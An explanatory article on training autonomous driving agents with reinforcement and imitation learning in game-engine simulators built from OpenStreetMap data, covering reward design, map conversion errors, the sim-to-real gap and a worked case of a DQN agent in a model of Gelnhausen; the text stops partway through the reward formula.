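# Training autonomous driving agents in game-engine simulators built from real map data, and how far the training transfers to real roads

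## Training a driving agent in simulation: the basic ideas

An autonomous driving agent is a program that takes in information about a vehicle's surroundings and returns driving commands. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent learns by trial and error. As it drives, a numerical reward scores what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its future reward. An untrained agent hits walls, cars and pedestrians many times before it improves, which would be unacceptable on a real road. Researchers therefore train agents in simulated towns, some of them built from maps of real ones, and then have to find out how much of the learned driving still works on a real vehicle.

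The amount of driving an agent needs is as much of an obstacle as the crashes. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a small neural network on 630 years' worth of simulated driving in the streets of Tartu, Estonia, which took eight to ten days on one graphics processor. An agent also makes fewer mistakes as it improves. Human drivers in the United States have about one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, and about one per 24,800 km in San Francisco, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), so an agent close to that standard would have to drive very long distances to encounter the errors it still has to unlearn.

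An agent can learn some narrow tasks in a real car. In *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment in which an agent learned lane following from a single camera in a handful of training episodes. Its reward was the distance covered before the safety driver took over. For anything that involves obstacles and other traffic, they suggest simulation, where a crash has almost no consequences.

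### The training loop

The simulator advances in small steps, for example ten per second. At each step *t*, the simulated world has a state, which includes the position and speed of every vehicle, the shape of the road and the colour of the traffic lights. The agent receives an observation, which is usually only part of that state. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) gave their RL agent the two most recent camera images, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, together with the car's speed, its distance to the goal, any collision damage and a route instruction such as "turn left". The agent then outputs an action, here a setting for steering, throttle and brake. The simulator computes the next state, a tenth of a second later, and returns a new observation and a reward. The function that maps observations to actions is called the policy. It is usually a neural network, and training changes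 its weights.

The designer has to write the reward down as a formula. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used

$$r = -1000\,\Delta d + 0.05\,\Delta v - 0.00002\,\Delta c - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta w)$$

where Δ marks the change since the previous step, *d* is the distance left to the goal in kilometres, *v* the speed in km/h, *c* the collision damage, and *s* and *w* the fractions of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the oncoming lane. A metre of progress earns one point. Driving fully onto the sidewalk costs two points, and since the formula counts only changes, the car gets them back when it returns to the road.

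Judged by the next reward alone, the car in the example should never brake, because braking costs both speed and progress. What RL maximises is the return, the sum of all later rewards, each weighted less the further off it lies:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the bend starts 50 m ahead and has a radius of 20 m, so that tyres with a friction coefficient of 1 can hold the car at up to about 50 km/h. With γ = 0.99, a car that keeps its speed collects about 43 points in the three seconds before it leaves the road and hits a wall, which ends the episode. A car that brakes evenly to 36 km/h collects about 42 points up to the bend and another 68 after it if it holds that speed. (These totals leave out the penalty for the damage.) With γ = 0.9, crashing scores higher,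 at roughly 16 points against 15 for braking, because rewards beyond the bend are discounted to almost nothing. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective the designer sets, and a poor choice can make crashing score higher than braking.

RL algorithms differ in how they use experience to improve the policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a value-based method, which learns an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return if the car takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. The agent drives by choosing the action with the highest estimated value. After enough crashes, braking 50 m before the bend has a higher estimated value than accelerating there. A DQN needs a limited set of actions to compare.

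Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method, in which the network directly outputs a probability for each action. The car drives a batch of episodes while a second network, the critic, predicts the return from each state. PPO then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than predicted and lowers that of the others. It also clips the objective, which removes any benefit from changing an action's probability beyond a set ratio, commonly 20 per cent. This prevents one lucky or unlucky batch from wrecking the policy. Sisask and colleagues trained with PPO, as did Wang (2026). Wang's system, *DriveZero*, turns recorded drives into interactive practice worlds.

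### Imitation of human drivers

Imitation learning is an older alternative to RL that needs no reward. The network learns from recordings to reproduce the action an expert took for each observation. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a person drove a simulated car with a physical steering wheel and pedals, keeping below 60 km/h and trying not to hit anything. The driver ignored traffic lights, so a network trained on such recordings will ignore them too.

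The well-known weakness of the method shows up in the bend. A competent driver rarely runs wide, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and an imitator that drifts a little ends up in situations it has never seen. Dosovitskiy and colleagues worked around this by pushing the steering off course at random moments during data collection, for half a second to two seconds at a time, so that the recordings would include corrections. (Most of their demonstrations, 80 per cent, came from an automated driver with access to the simulator's exact data, and only the rest from a human.)

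In their comparison, RL did much worse than imitation learning. On trips through a simulated town with cars and pedestrians, the imitation agent reached its goal 83 per cent of the time and the RL agent 7 per cent. In a second town that neither had seen, the figures fell to 38 and 2 per cent. The RL agent had trained on about 12 days of simulated driving, and the imitation agent on 14 hours of recordings. The RL agent did better at avoiding pedestrians in the training town, covering 17.8 km between collisions with them, compared with 6.35 km for the imitation agent. The researchers suspected that RL did poorly because they had not tuned its training settings or taken measures against overfitting, and they noted that its ten million training steps were few by RL standards.

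That result is better evidence about RL with little training than about RL in general. With far more training, RL compares more favourably with imitation, and critics now often object to imitation instead. Wang argues that imitation ties a system to the quality and variety of the recorded drives, and Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, make a similar criticism of planners that meet new situations. However, maximising reward does not in itself teach a policy to drive as people do. *SPACeR* (2025) treats this divergence as a main obstacle to real-world use, since human drivers may be unable to predict what such a car will do. Several recent systems therefore combine RL with imitation.

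### Game engines, CARLA and Unity

With either method, the agent needs a simulated world to practise in. Most of that world can come from a game engine, which is software that draws three-dimensional scenes and computes how the objects in them move and collide. For the car in the bend, the engine calculates whether the tyres grip, renders the front camera's view, and detects contact with the wall, which the reward formula needs as an input.

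CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built on Unreal Engine 4. Their first version had two towns designed by artists, one with 2.9 km of road for training and one with 1.4 km for testing. According to its documentation, CARLA runs as two programs, a server that computes the physics and sensor data and a client through which the user's code controls vehicles and conditions. A built-in traffic manager drives the other cars. CARLA (2024) announced in its release notes for 0.10.0 that versions for Unreal Engine 4.26 and 5.5 would coexist, so two experiments "in CARLA" may have used different rendering and content. The current version, CARLA 1.0, runs on Unreal Engine 5.8, and TIER IV (2026), a company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, has contributed native Autoware support.

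Unity is a general-purpose game engine. Ye and colleagues note that basic Unity, unlike CARLA, is not explicitly a driving simulation, so a team that starts from Unity has to add the roads, traffic and simulated sensors. But it can build any town it likes, for instance from OpenStreetMap, a freely licensed map of the world.

Rendering images is slow, so a second family of simulators skips it. Gigaflow, PufferDrive and Waymax represent traffic as a list of objects and lanes. The agent of Sisask and colleagues observes the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects and the positions of the 200 nearest pieces of road, all within 100 m. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) puts Gigaflow and PufferDrive at hundreds of thousands of steps per second, and Charraut and colleagues report 10.5 million for OpenGigaflow on eight GPUs. At that speed, the whole 2017 RL training run would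 take about a second, although its steps included camera images. This speed makes large-scale self-play practical, in which copies of the same policy drive the other cars.

The saving makes training less realistic, because these agents train on privileged state, meaning exact positions and speeds that a real car must estimate from its sensors. The physics can also be crude. In the early Tartu experiments, agents took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, until the researchers added a limit on tyre grip.

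### The sim-to-real gap

Those impossible cornering speeds are a small example of the sim-to-real gap, the differences between the simulator and the real world that change how a policy performs. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap and points out that a simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world can hide failures and create false confidence, while one with faults of its own can produce false alarms.

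The gap between a simulated town and real roads has four main parts. The road geometry may be wrong, for example if the map gives a bend a radius of 25 m when the real radius is 20 m. The vehicle physics may be wrong, so that the same steering command turns the real car less. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) lists wheelbase, steering ratio, actuator delays and tyre-road contact among the usual causes. The sensor images differ in texture, lighting and camera artefacts. Developers try to offset these differences with domain randomisation, which means randomly varying the simulator's appearance or physics during training. Other road users also behave differently. Rule-based traffic seldom includes a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars, and *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) adds that local driving habits change how cars interact.

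Other authors divide the sim-to-real gap differently. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) divides it into only an appearance gap and a content gap, while Lambertenghi and colleagues separate out two further components: the car's estimate of its own position and the computer that runs the driving software. Both can matter a good deal to a policy that was always given the car's exact position in training.

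The parts also make each other worse. In the bend, an unfamiliar image leads the policy to steer a little late, and the real car's slower steering delays the turn further. *Sim2Real-AD* describes this interaction between observation and dynamics. Because of it, the car can leave the road even when separate tests of the camera and the steering both look acceptable.

The size of the gap depends on the driving system and the task. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared the same driving software in simulation and on a physical vehicle, and measured the distance between the two paths. For a system that maps sensor input directly to driving commands, the paths were 0.53 m apart in one scenario and 3.25 m apart in another that required it to avoid obstacles. For a modular system with lidar, a laser distance sensor, the distances were 0.31 m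 and 1.37 m. In the obstacle scenario, the first system left the road in every purely simulated run, but it completed every run in a mixed-reality setup that brought its path within 0.30 m of the real one. The failures in pure simulation therefore look like false alarms.

### Four levels of transfer

"The policy transferred" can mean several things. A researcher may have moved it to another simulator, to recorded real traffic, to a closed test track or to public roads. Each setting makes different parts of the world real:

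| Level | Road geometry | Vehicle physics | Sensor images | Other road users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another simulator | simulated | simulated, by a different model | simulated or absent | simulated |
| Recorded real traffic | from real maps | simulated | recorded, reconstructed or absent | replayed, or simulated from a recorded start |
| Closed test track | real, chosen by the testers | real | real | staged, virtual or absent |
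| Public roads | real | real | real | real |

A policy can fail completely even when it is only moved to another simulator. When Sisask and colleagues trained without random variation in how strongly the car responded to steering and acceleration, their policies made no meaningful progress in the CARLA simulator because they steered too much or too little. Success in a second simulator shows that a policy does not depend on the quirks of one program, but both programs may still share the same error.

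Recorded traffic provides real streets and real situations, but a replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the policy does. Some tests therefore use a driving model to control the other cars, as Sisask and colleagues did in Waymax. The scoring can also mislead. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) explains that if the score is the average distance from the human driver's recorded path, a car that stays in its lane at a different speed can score worse than one that swerves off the road. A better test runs in closed loop, meaning that the policy's actions change what it observes next.

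Closed-track testing is the first level that uses a full-size car with real tyres and cameras. Many experiments use model cars instead, but Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that small-scale physical driving does not by itself show that a policy will transfer to full-size vehicles. Even with a full-size car, the testers choose the bends, weather and surprises, so a policy can pass every staged test and still fail to respond correctly when another driver waves it through.

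Tests on public roads lack that control, and they must cover long distances to be informative. If crashes occur at random, a driver with the San Francisco rate of one crash per 24,800 km will finish a 100 km trial without a crash 99.6 per cent of the time. A driver who crashes ten times as often will do so 96 per cent of the time, so one crash-free trial of that length barely distinguishes the two. Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimate in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability in terms of injuries and deaths would take millions of miles of driving, and possibly billions.

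## Turning map data into a simulated road network

A simulated copy of a real street has to reproduce the street's course, width and lanes, and how those lanes connect to other streets. OpenStreetMap (OSM), which volunteers edit, holds part of this information. Conversion software fills the gaps with default values and guesses, and the agent learns to drive on the result. Following one street through this process shows how large the errors can get. The example used here is a two-way street in a town, with one 2.75 m lane in each direction and a bend of 30 m radius.

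### Nodes, ways, relations and tags

In OpenStreetMap, a node is a point with a latitude and a longitude. A way is an ordered list of nodes and usually represents a stretch of road. A relation groups several of these objects, for example to forbid a left turn from one way into another. Tags, which are key-value pairs, describe each object. *What is a typical signalized intersection in a city?* (Qu, Valiveru and colleagues, 2024) shows the entry for a street in Salt Lake City. It has the tags `highway=secondary`, `lanes=3`, `maxspeed=35 mph` and `oneway=yes`, along with the street's name, its asphalt surface and the permitted turns from each lane. A traffic light in the same city is a node with the tag `highway=traffic_signals`.

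Many streets are mapped in much less detail, because mappers choose which tags to add. *How Good Is Open Bicycle Infrastructure Data?* (2023) notes that the OSM community has best practices but does not enforce them. The example street might have only a handful of nodes and the single tag `highway=residential`. Its way is a line, which records the street's course but not its width.

A game engine works in metres, so the converter must first project the map's coordinates onto a plane. Netconvert, the tool for importing road networks into the open-source traffic simulator SUMO, does this automatically, according to SUMO's *OpenStreetMap* guide. It uses the UTM projection, which flattens the globe in strips six degrees of longitude wide and keeps distances within a town correct to about 0.1 per cent. A point in Germany lies more than 5,000 km from the UTM origin, and at that distance an engine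 that stores positions as 32-bit numbers can place objects only to the nearest half metre. The origin therefore has to move to the town. Thomas, Gedela and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Constructing a Digital Twin of a Physical Testbed*. An imported elevation model reset their map's origin, and the offset disrupted the physics engines until the team corrected it.

### Centrelines

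OSM records a bend as a series of points, and a converter that joins them with straight lines cuts the curve. If the nodes lie a distance *c* apart on an arc of radius *r*, the straight line misses the arc by at most

$$e = r - \sqrt{r^2 - \frac{c^2}{4}} \approx \frac{c^2}{8r}$$

Straight lines between nodes 20 m apart deviate from a bend of 30 m radius by up to 1.7 m. This error grows with the square of the spacing, so placing nodes 10 m apart would reduce it to 0.4 m. On a bend of 200 m radius, the error at 20 m spacing would be only 0.25 m.

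At each node on the example bend, the simulated street turns abruptly by 39 degrees. An agent that trains there learns to drive straight for 20 m and then steer hard, whereas the real bend requires one steady steering angle. The displacement matters less, at least if the map is used only for training, because the agent steers by what it observes around the car and can still learn from a bend that is slightly out of place. Displacement becomes dangerous when the real car takes its path from the same map.

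Some converters smooth the line. Zhao, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Digital Twin Construction for Highway Scenarios Using LiDAR Point Clouds*, insert a point every half metre along the OSM line of a motorway ramp, smooth the points with a filter and then fit polynomials to them. This removes the sharp corners but does not reliably restore the missing arc, because the inserted points lie on the straight segments between the original nodes. A curve through the original nodes would probably come closer to the arc.

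### Lane number and width

Zhao and colleagues' program sets the number of lanes from the tag `lanes:forward` if it exists, otherwise from `lanes`, and failing that from the number of entries in `turn:lanes`. If all three are missing, it assumes three lanes for a motorway, two for a trunk or primary road and one for anything else. Using `lanes` is reasonable on motorways, where each direction has its own way. On an ordinary two-way street, `lanes` counts both directions together, so the same rule would give the example street two lanes in each direction.

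Width is harder to find. *Intersection Warning System for Occlusion Risks using Relational Local Dynamic Maps* (2023) derives lanes from OSM by multiplying the number of lanes by an assumed width, and notes that real lanes range from 2.25 to 4.0 m once minor roads are included. Using German design rules for each type of road reduces the error to at most 25 cm per lane. General-purpose converters are cruder and produce different widths. Netconvert gave a street in Turin a lane 3.20 m wide. SUMO defaults to 3.65 m when it reads a road file that gives no width, and an older edition of CARLA's *Generate maps with OpenStreetMap* lists a default of 4.0 m. Depending on the tool, the example street, which is 5.5 m wide, could become 6.4, 7.3 or 8 m wide.

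A default lane width of 3.5 m would make a two-lane street 7 m wide in the simulator when it is really 5.5 m wide. A car 1.8 m wide then has 85 cm to spare on each side of its lane, compared with 48 cm in reality. An agent that drifts 60 cm from the middle of the lane never touches a line in the simulator, but on the real street it would cross into the oncoming lane or hit the kerb. It also passes oncoming cars with a gap of 1.7 m where the real gap would be 95 cm, so training does not teach it to slow down for them.

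On the inside of the bend, the width error adds to the centreline error. Halfway between two nodes, the middle of the simulated inner lane lies 3.45 m inside the true centreline, but the edge of the real road is only 2.75 m from that centreline. A real car following the simulated lane by satellite positioning alone would have almost its whole width on the pavement.

### Junctions and traffic lights

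Where roads meet, netconvert splits the ways and creates a separate edge for each direction of travel. By default, it then uses heuristics to connect incoming lanes to outgoing lanes, and takes only the turn restrictions from OSM. An option makes it read the turn markings too, but it then treats every unmarked lane as a straight-ahead lane, which may be wrong, according to SUMO. If the lanes are connected incorrectly, an agent following a route through the junction can learn to turn left from a lane reserved for traffic going straight.

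OSM represents a street with a tram line or a strip of grass down the middle as two parallel ways, so a side street crosses it at two junctions a few metres apart. netconvert can merge nearby junctions, but it sometimes merges the wrong ones, and complicated groups need checking by hand. If the two junctions stay separate, the short edges between them tend to cause jams and even deadlocks. The agent then spends part of its training in congestion caused only by the conversion.

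Mappers often place a traffic-light node some way ahead of the junction, so the converter must infer what it controls and where cars should stop. With SUMO's recommended settings, netconvert looks for signal nodes within 25 m and by default requires one on every approach, so a single missing node can leave the whole junction without lights. In some regions OSM has no traffic-light data. CARLA therefore offers a setting that puts lights at every junction, but an agent trained on the resulting map never has to give way at a junction without them. The signal timings are also invented. SUMO's default fixed-time plans don't account for actual traffic and may work poorly when it is heavy.

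### The OpenDRIVE file

Most driving simulators expect the road network in OpenDRIVE, an open XML standard from the industry association ASAM. Each road has a reference line, made up of pieces such as straight lines, arcs and cubic curves. A point on the road has two coordinates, the distance *s* along this line and the sideways offset *t* from it. Lanes to the right of the line have negative numbers and lanes to the left positive ones. The centre lane, number 0, has no width. For every other lane, the file gives the width as a cubic polynomial,

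$$w(ds) = a + b\,ds + c\,ds^2 + d\,ds^3$$

where *ds* is the distance from the point at which that polynomial begins. The rules in ASAM's *11.6 Lane geometry* require a width for the full length of each lane section. Further elements hold the elevation, the signals and the links between roads.

Santonato (2020), in *A Complete End-to-End Simulation Flow for Autonomous Driving Frameworks*, prints the OpenDRIVE entry that netconvert produced for a piece of Corso Verona in Turin. The entry describes a straight road 44.33 m long, with all four elevation coefficients at zero, so the road is flat. It has one driving lane with a constant width of 3.20 m, a speed limit of 13.89 m/s (50 km/h), and an empty list of signals. The conversion had dropped traffic lights and signs, and some junctions had the wrong shape.

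The length is given to eight decimal places, but it is only as accurate as the end points the volunteers drew. *Bridging Simulation and Usability* (2025), a paper on building test scenarios, prefers OpenDRIVE to OSM's own format because OpenDRIVE can describe roads to the centimetre, including curvature and elevation. Converting an OSM street to OpenDRIVE does not give it that accuracy.

OpenDRIVE has reached version 1.9.0, but converters lag behind. In 2020, netconvert wrote version 1.4, and the new converter in *OpenTwinMap* (Richardson and Sprinkle, 2025) still implements that version.

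### Road surface, elevation and buildings

The OpenDRIVE file only describes the roads, and the car needs a solid surface to drive on. CARLA can build one directly. Its converter, Osm2Odr, originally adapted from netconvert, turns the OSM file into OpenDRIVE, and the simulator then lays a mesh of triangles along each lane. The guide's example places the mesh points 2 m apart. On the 30 m bend, that spacing adds less than 2 cm of error, and a finer mesh would not reduce the 1.7 m error that comes from the map.

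Everything around this mesh is empty space. CARLA makes lanes slightly wider at junctions to stop cars from falling off (CARLA, *OpenDRIVE standalone mode*). The agent therefore gets extra room where a real driver has to steer most precisely. CARLA can also put walls along the road, but the OSM guide advises against them because OSM roads in opposite directions would produce overlapping walls and false collisions.

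If the map does not record a kerb, the natural place to put one is the outer edge of the last lane. Any error in the lane width then shifts the kerb as well.

Elevation usually has to come from another source. SUMO can read heights from OSM nodes, but few nodes have them, and the feature is experimental according to its guide. Thomas and colleagues added a terrain model from the US Geological Survey. A flat simulated road leaves out the effect of slope on braking. On a 5 per cent downhill slope, gravity reduces a car's deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². A car that brakes at 5 m/s² on the flat would then need 21.4 m to stop from 50 km/h, instead of 19.3 m. An agent trained only on flat roads would stop about 2 m too late.

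CARLA's *Digital Twin Tool* also generates buildings. According to its documentation, it takes roads, building outlines and building heights from OSM, then generates façades in an office style for tall buildings and a shop or residential style for smaller ones. An area of 2 × 2 km takes about ten minutes to generate and possibly several hours to save. The documentation still describes the tool as experimental, and Richardson and Sprinkle note that it cannot handle bridges or overpasses. The generated town roughly matches the streets and blocks of the real one, but not its walls, windows or trees.

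RoadRunner, a commercial editor from MathWorks, is the main alternative. It can import OSM or OpenDRIVE data, and the user then repairs lanes and junctions by hand before exporting the map. CARLA's *Content authoring* guide recommends it as the best application for custom maps, and the CARLA 1.0 documentation still lists it as the road-network editor. For maps with elevation, CARLA's *Create a Large Map in RoadRunner* advises a maximum of 20 × 20 km, beyond which the export may crash. Users still need local knowledge to check the imported data. When Thomas and colleagues imported an area of about 1 km², RoadRunner filled missing tags with defaults, many of which they had to correct.

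### Starting points and routes

Training also needs starting points and routes for the car. According to CARLA's *Maps and navigation*, the simulator provides a pair of waypoints for every lane through a junction, one at each end. A route planner can link these to the lanes between junctions, so if the map connects lanes incorrectly, the route can include a wrong turn.

The choice of starting points determines what the agent practises. In *Simulated Autonomous Driving in a Realistic Driving Environment using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klose and Mester (2018) built a Unity model of the German town of Gelnhausen from OpenStreetMap data. After each collision, the car restarted at one of 64 places, chosen at random. If a roundabout were close to only one of these places, the car would start near it in fewer than 2 per cent of restarts.

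The edge of the map also needs attention because the roads stop there. CARLA's traffic manager removes vehicles that reach the end of a road. In Santonato's experience, RoadRunner adds a U-turn at every dead end, so a through street cut off by the map's edge can end in a U-turn that does not exist in reality.

### How complete and accurate the data are

The fewer tags the map has, the more values the converter has to assume. Qu and colleagues found that 54 per cent of road segments in Salt Lake City had a tag for the number of lanes, 43 per cent for the speed limit, 6 per cent for turn lanes and 1 per cent for gradient. When residential streets were excluded, the shares rose to 83 per cent for the number of lanes and 64 per cent for the speed limit. Some missing tags are harmless, since a street without turn lanes doesn't need a tag for them. A missing speed limit is more serious, because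 netconvert replaces it with a value for the type of road, and its standard values suit rural roads and motorways. Users have to load a separate file to get typical town speeds. According to SUMO's guide, the values "were set-up ad-hoc and are not yet verified".

Existing tags can also be wrong. *An Open-Source Tool for Reproducible Freeway Network Extraction from OpenStreetMap* (2026) compared extracted motorways with aerial photographs and found 20 lane errors, even though every way had a lane count. Only three ramps needed adding or deleting. Merge points were often slightly out of place, which hardly matters in a traffic-flow model that divides the road into long sections but matters more to an agent that has to learn where to change lanes.

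Quality also varies from place to place. *Urban context and delivery performance* (2024) reports that OSM is generally more complete in cities than in the countryside, and that building positions tend to be most accurate in populous districts. But a Dublin study cited by Qu and colleagues found OSM data wrong or missing at some high-density locations. It also found errors in Google Maps and Bing Maps, and could not determine which of the three was most accurate. To avoid this problem, Santonato inspected several districts of Turin and chose one where the OSM roads were complete. That is sensible for a demonstration, but the result is little evidence of how the method would perform in an average district.

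The most relevant measurements of position error come from finished simulator maps. Thomas and colleagues compared their CARLA map with a laser scan of the real site and found a root-mean-square error of 1.83 m and a mean distance of 1.08 m between the two sets of points. These figures include trees, buildings and surface detail as well as roads, so they do not isolate the error in the OpenStreetMap data. The team suspected that objects and vegetation accounted for much of the difference.

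### Automated pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Several recent projects try to correct OSM with measurements rather than by hand. Zhao and colleagues drove a BMW with a roof-mounted lidar along motorways to measure the road edges and lane markings, and used OSM only for the ramps the car had not driven. Their program fits the road in segments of about 100 m, sorts the lane markings into parallel lines, and writes an OpenDRIVE file that two simulators could load without manual changes.

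Over six stretches of motorway, the sideways error averaged 0.74 m, with 0.60 m for road edges and 0.88 m for lane boundaries, about a quarter of a 3.5 m lane. The team measured the error against the same lidar recordings they had used to build the map, so it reflects how well the curves fit the recordings and excludes any error in the car's own position. It also excludes the ramps from OSM, which are probably less accurate.

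*OpenTwinMap*, which is designed for cities, shifts OSM roads to match lidar scans, then produces an OpenDRIVE file and a mesh for Unreal Engine. In November 2025 it could handle simple roads, terrain, overpasses and basic bridges, but junctions and buildings were still planned. Without junctions, an agent could not yet learn to turn at a crossroads on its maps.

*Ozone* (2026), a platform for transport research, distributes finished CARLA maps with traffic recordings from the same sites, so its users don't have to convert the map data themselves. The maps combine OSM roads with aerial images and elevation data, and the developers refined them with laser surveys and street-level references. They work well for studying those sites, but a researcher who needs a different town still has to build its map.

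### Open maps, HD maps and copies built by hand

A high-definition (HD) map avoids most of the guessing because a survey vehicle has measured the lanes. *Automatic Odometry-Less OpenDRIVE Generation From Sparse Point Clouds* (2024) cites a Taiwanese standard for such maps that requires errors below 30 cm, less than half the average error that Zhao and colleagues achieved. Making an HD map takes special equipment, long processing and manual correction, and the map covers only the roads that the vehicle has driven.

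| | Open map (OSM) | HD map | Copy built by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | free data, then conversion and repairs | survey vehicle, processing, correction | many hours of modelling |
| Coverage | worldwide but uneven | surveyed roads | a few districts or junctions |
| Accuracy | variable, with lane widths often assumed | centimetres to decimetres | depends on the modellers and their references |
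| Updating | anyone can edit, but the simulator map needs a new conversion | new survey | new modelling work |

Measuring roads may become cheaper. *Automatic Odometry-Less OpenDRIVE Generation From Sparse Point Clouds* reconstructed a motorway from 44.8 km of lidar recordings with only moderate demands on calibration. The reconstructed lanes averaged 3.56 m wide, close to the regulation 3.5 m. The method would remove most of the width error on the example street if it worked as well in towns, where parked cars hide the kerb and many streets have no lane markings.

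Building a simulated town by hand makes sense when its appearance matters. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) modelled their Unity simulator, *GarchingSim*, on towns around their workplace at the Technical University of Munich. Artists made the buildings, roads and crossings from scratch in the modelling program 3ds Max. The team placed the traffic signs by hand, wrote scripts for the traffic lights and drew the paths that other cars follow. Users can change the weather and lighting. An agent that drives by camera sees façades and crossings that resemble the real ones, whereas CARLA's automatic tool would generate fictional ones. The realistic façades don't help an agent that receives only lane positions and a list of nearby vehicles.

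Zhou and colleagues wanted the simulated streets to resemble the real map so that they could evaluate how well simulation results carry over to reality. They write that the resemblance is close, but they report no measured error. A street can look right in a picture even if its lanes are half a metre too wide.

Replaying recorded traffic on a map is a stricter check of its accuracy. *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* (Osiński, Miłoś and colleagues, 2020) used nine hand-built CARLA maps, two of American motorways and seven of German roundabouts, and replayed real vehicles' recorded paths on them while an RL agent drove one of the cars. If a lane is in the wrong place on such a map, the replayed cars visibly drive beside it. A lane change counted as successful only if the agent stayed within 30 cm of the target lane for at least a second, so a lane drawn half a metre out of place could also cause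 a correct manoeuvre to be scored as a failure and train the agent to avoid it.

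## Learning to drive in a simulated copy of one town

In 2018, Klose and Mester used their Unity model of Gelnhausen, a flawed copy of the town's real streets, to test whether a deep Q-network (DQN) could learn to drive on a realistic road network in a reasonable time. DQN is an algorithm that had already learned to play Atari games. The simulated car was alone on the roads and had no destination. Its task was to keep moving at about 29 km/h without touching the kerb.

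### Distances instead of images

The conversion software coloured the 3D model by type of object, so the road was already distinct from its surroundings. Klose and Mester chose this kind of model because they assumed another system had solved perception and wanted to study only the driving. The agent received no images. It measured the distance to the kerb along 25 rays, which fanned out over 180 degrees and reached 12 m, like a very simple lidar. Neighbouring rays were 7.5 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of 1.6 m at full range, wide enough to miss the tip of a traffic island.

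The agent also received its forward speed, its rate of turn and the target speed of 8 m/s, which made 28 numbers in total. The neural network had 30 inputs, these 28 plus two that described a possible action, one for the pedals and one for the steering. Its single output was the estimated return for that action in that situation. The program ran the network once for each available action and chose the action with the highest estimate.

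The agent could combine 20 pedal settings, from half braking to half throttle, with 100 steering settings, giving 2,000 possible actions. It chose a new action every ten simulation steps. In between, the program moved the controls gradually from the old setting to the new one, since a real car does not respond instantly. Klose and Mester also tried giving the agent its earlier measurements, but it learned best from the current ones alone.

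### Restricting the action space

Most of the 2,000 actions make no sense at a given moment, such as steering fully left on a straight road. Klose and Mester therefore wrote a module that finds the directions in which the rays reach furthest and assigns each to one of five sectors. The module also splits the steering settings into five matching groups of 20. If the road opens to the far left, the agent can choose only among the 20 leftmost settings. It can still use every pedal setting, so 400 actions remain.

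At a junction the road opens in several directions, so the module also needs to remember which one it has picked. It does this with a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states, here three:

- In the first state, there is only one open direction and the module takes it.
- When several directions appear, it enters the second state and picks one at random.
- In the third state, it keeps to that choice by selecting whichever open direction lies closest to the previous one, until only one remains.

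Without the third state, the module could switch from the left branch to the right one halfway through the junction and send the car into the corner between them.

Because this module excludes other directions, even an agent that steered at random would head roughly along the road. Klose and Mester did not report a run without the restriction, or one with the restriction and random actions. Their claim that the restriction speeds up learning is plausible, but the experiment does not show by how much, or how much of the final skill came from the network rather than the module.

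Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) later made such a comparison in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, training agents in one CARLA town with nine different sets of steering actions. They distinguish reduction, which permanently shrinks the set of actions, from masking, which temporarily disables some actions, as the Gelnhausen module did. The agent that learned fastest chose a small change to the current steering angle instead of an absolute angle. It began to converge after about a million steps, roughly twice as fast as an agent with all 11 steering positions in the same range. Two agents with only three fixed positions did worse, probably because they could not manoeuvre well enough.

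The agent that learned faster did not always drive better. It always arrived on straight routes, while the agent with the full set arrived half the time. On routes with one turn, however, the agent with the full set had the highest success rate, and on routes with several turns the two agents tied at 50 per cent. These figures are rough because they come from only five test runs per route, all in the training town.

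### Forty hours of training

For the first 100,000 steps, the Gelnhausen agent chose actions at random from the restricted set. The share of random actions then fell steadily, to about 1 per cent by step 560,000. Random actions always included some throttle to keep the car moving during exploration, so the agent never braked during the first phase. It could learn what braking does only once it began using its own estimates to choose some of the actions.

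After about 5 million steps, which took 40 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card, the car drove through the town "nearly collision-free". It slowed down before tight bends and junctions, and also on narrow straight roads. Klose and Mester considered the latter remarkable because only the ray distances indicated the difficulty. They trained ten copies of the agent and plotted the average reward, but they didn't report collisions per kilometre, so how close the driving came to collision-free is unknown.

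They attributed the remaining crashes to the sensors and the target speed rather than the agent, because in most cases the rays had not detected the obstacle in time. At 8 m/s a car covers the 12 m range in 1.5 seconds. Stopping within that distance requires a deceleration of 2.7 m/s², which is moderate braking for a real car if it starts at once. The agent could use only half the brake travel and had to wait for its next decision, so the explanation may be right. But a better policy might have approached blind corners more slowly. A run with longer rays or a lower target speed would have helped separate the two explanations.

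### The reward, worked through

A collision cost the agent 20 points. At every other decision, the reward was

$$R = R_1 + R_2 + R_3 - 3, \qquad R_i = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_i}{\theta_i}\right)^2\right)$$

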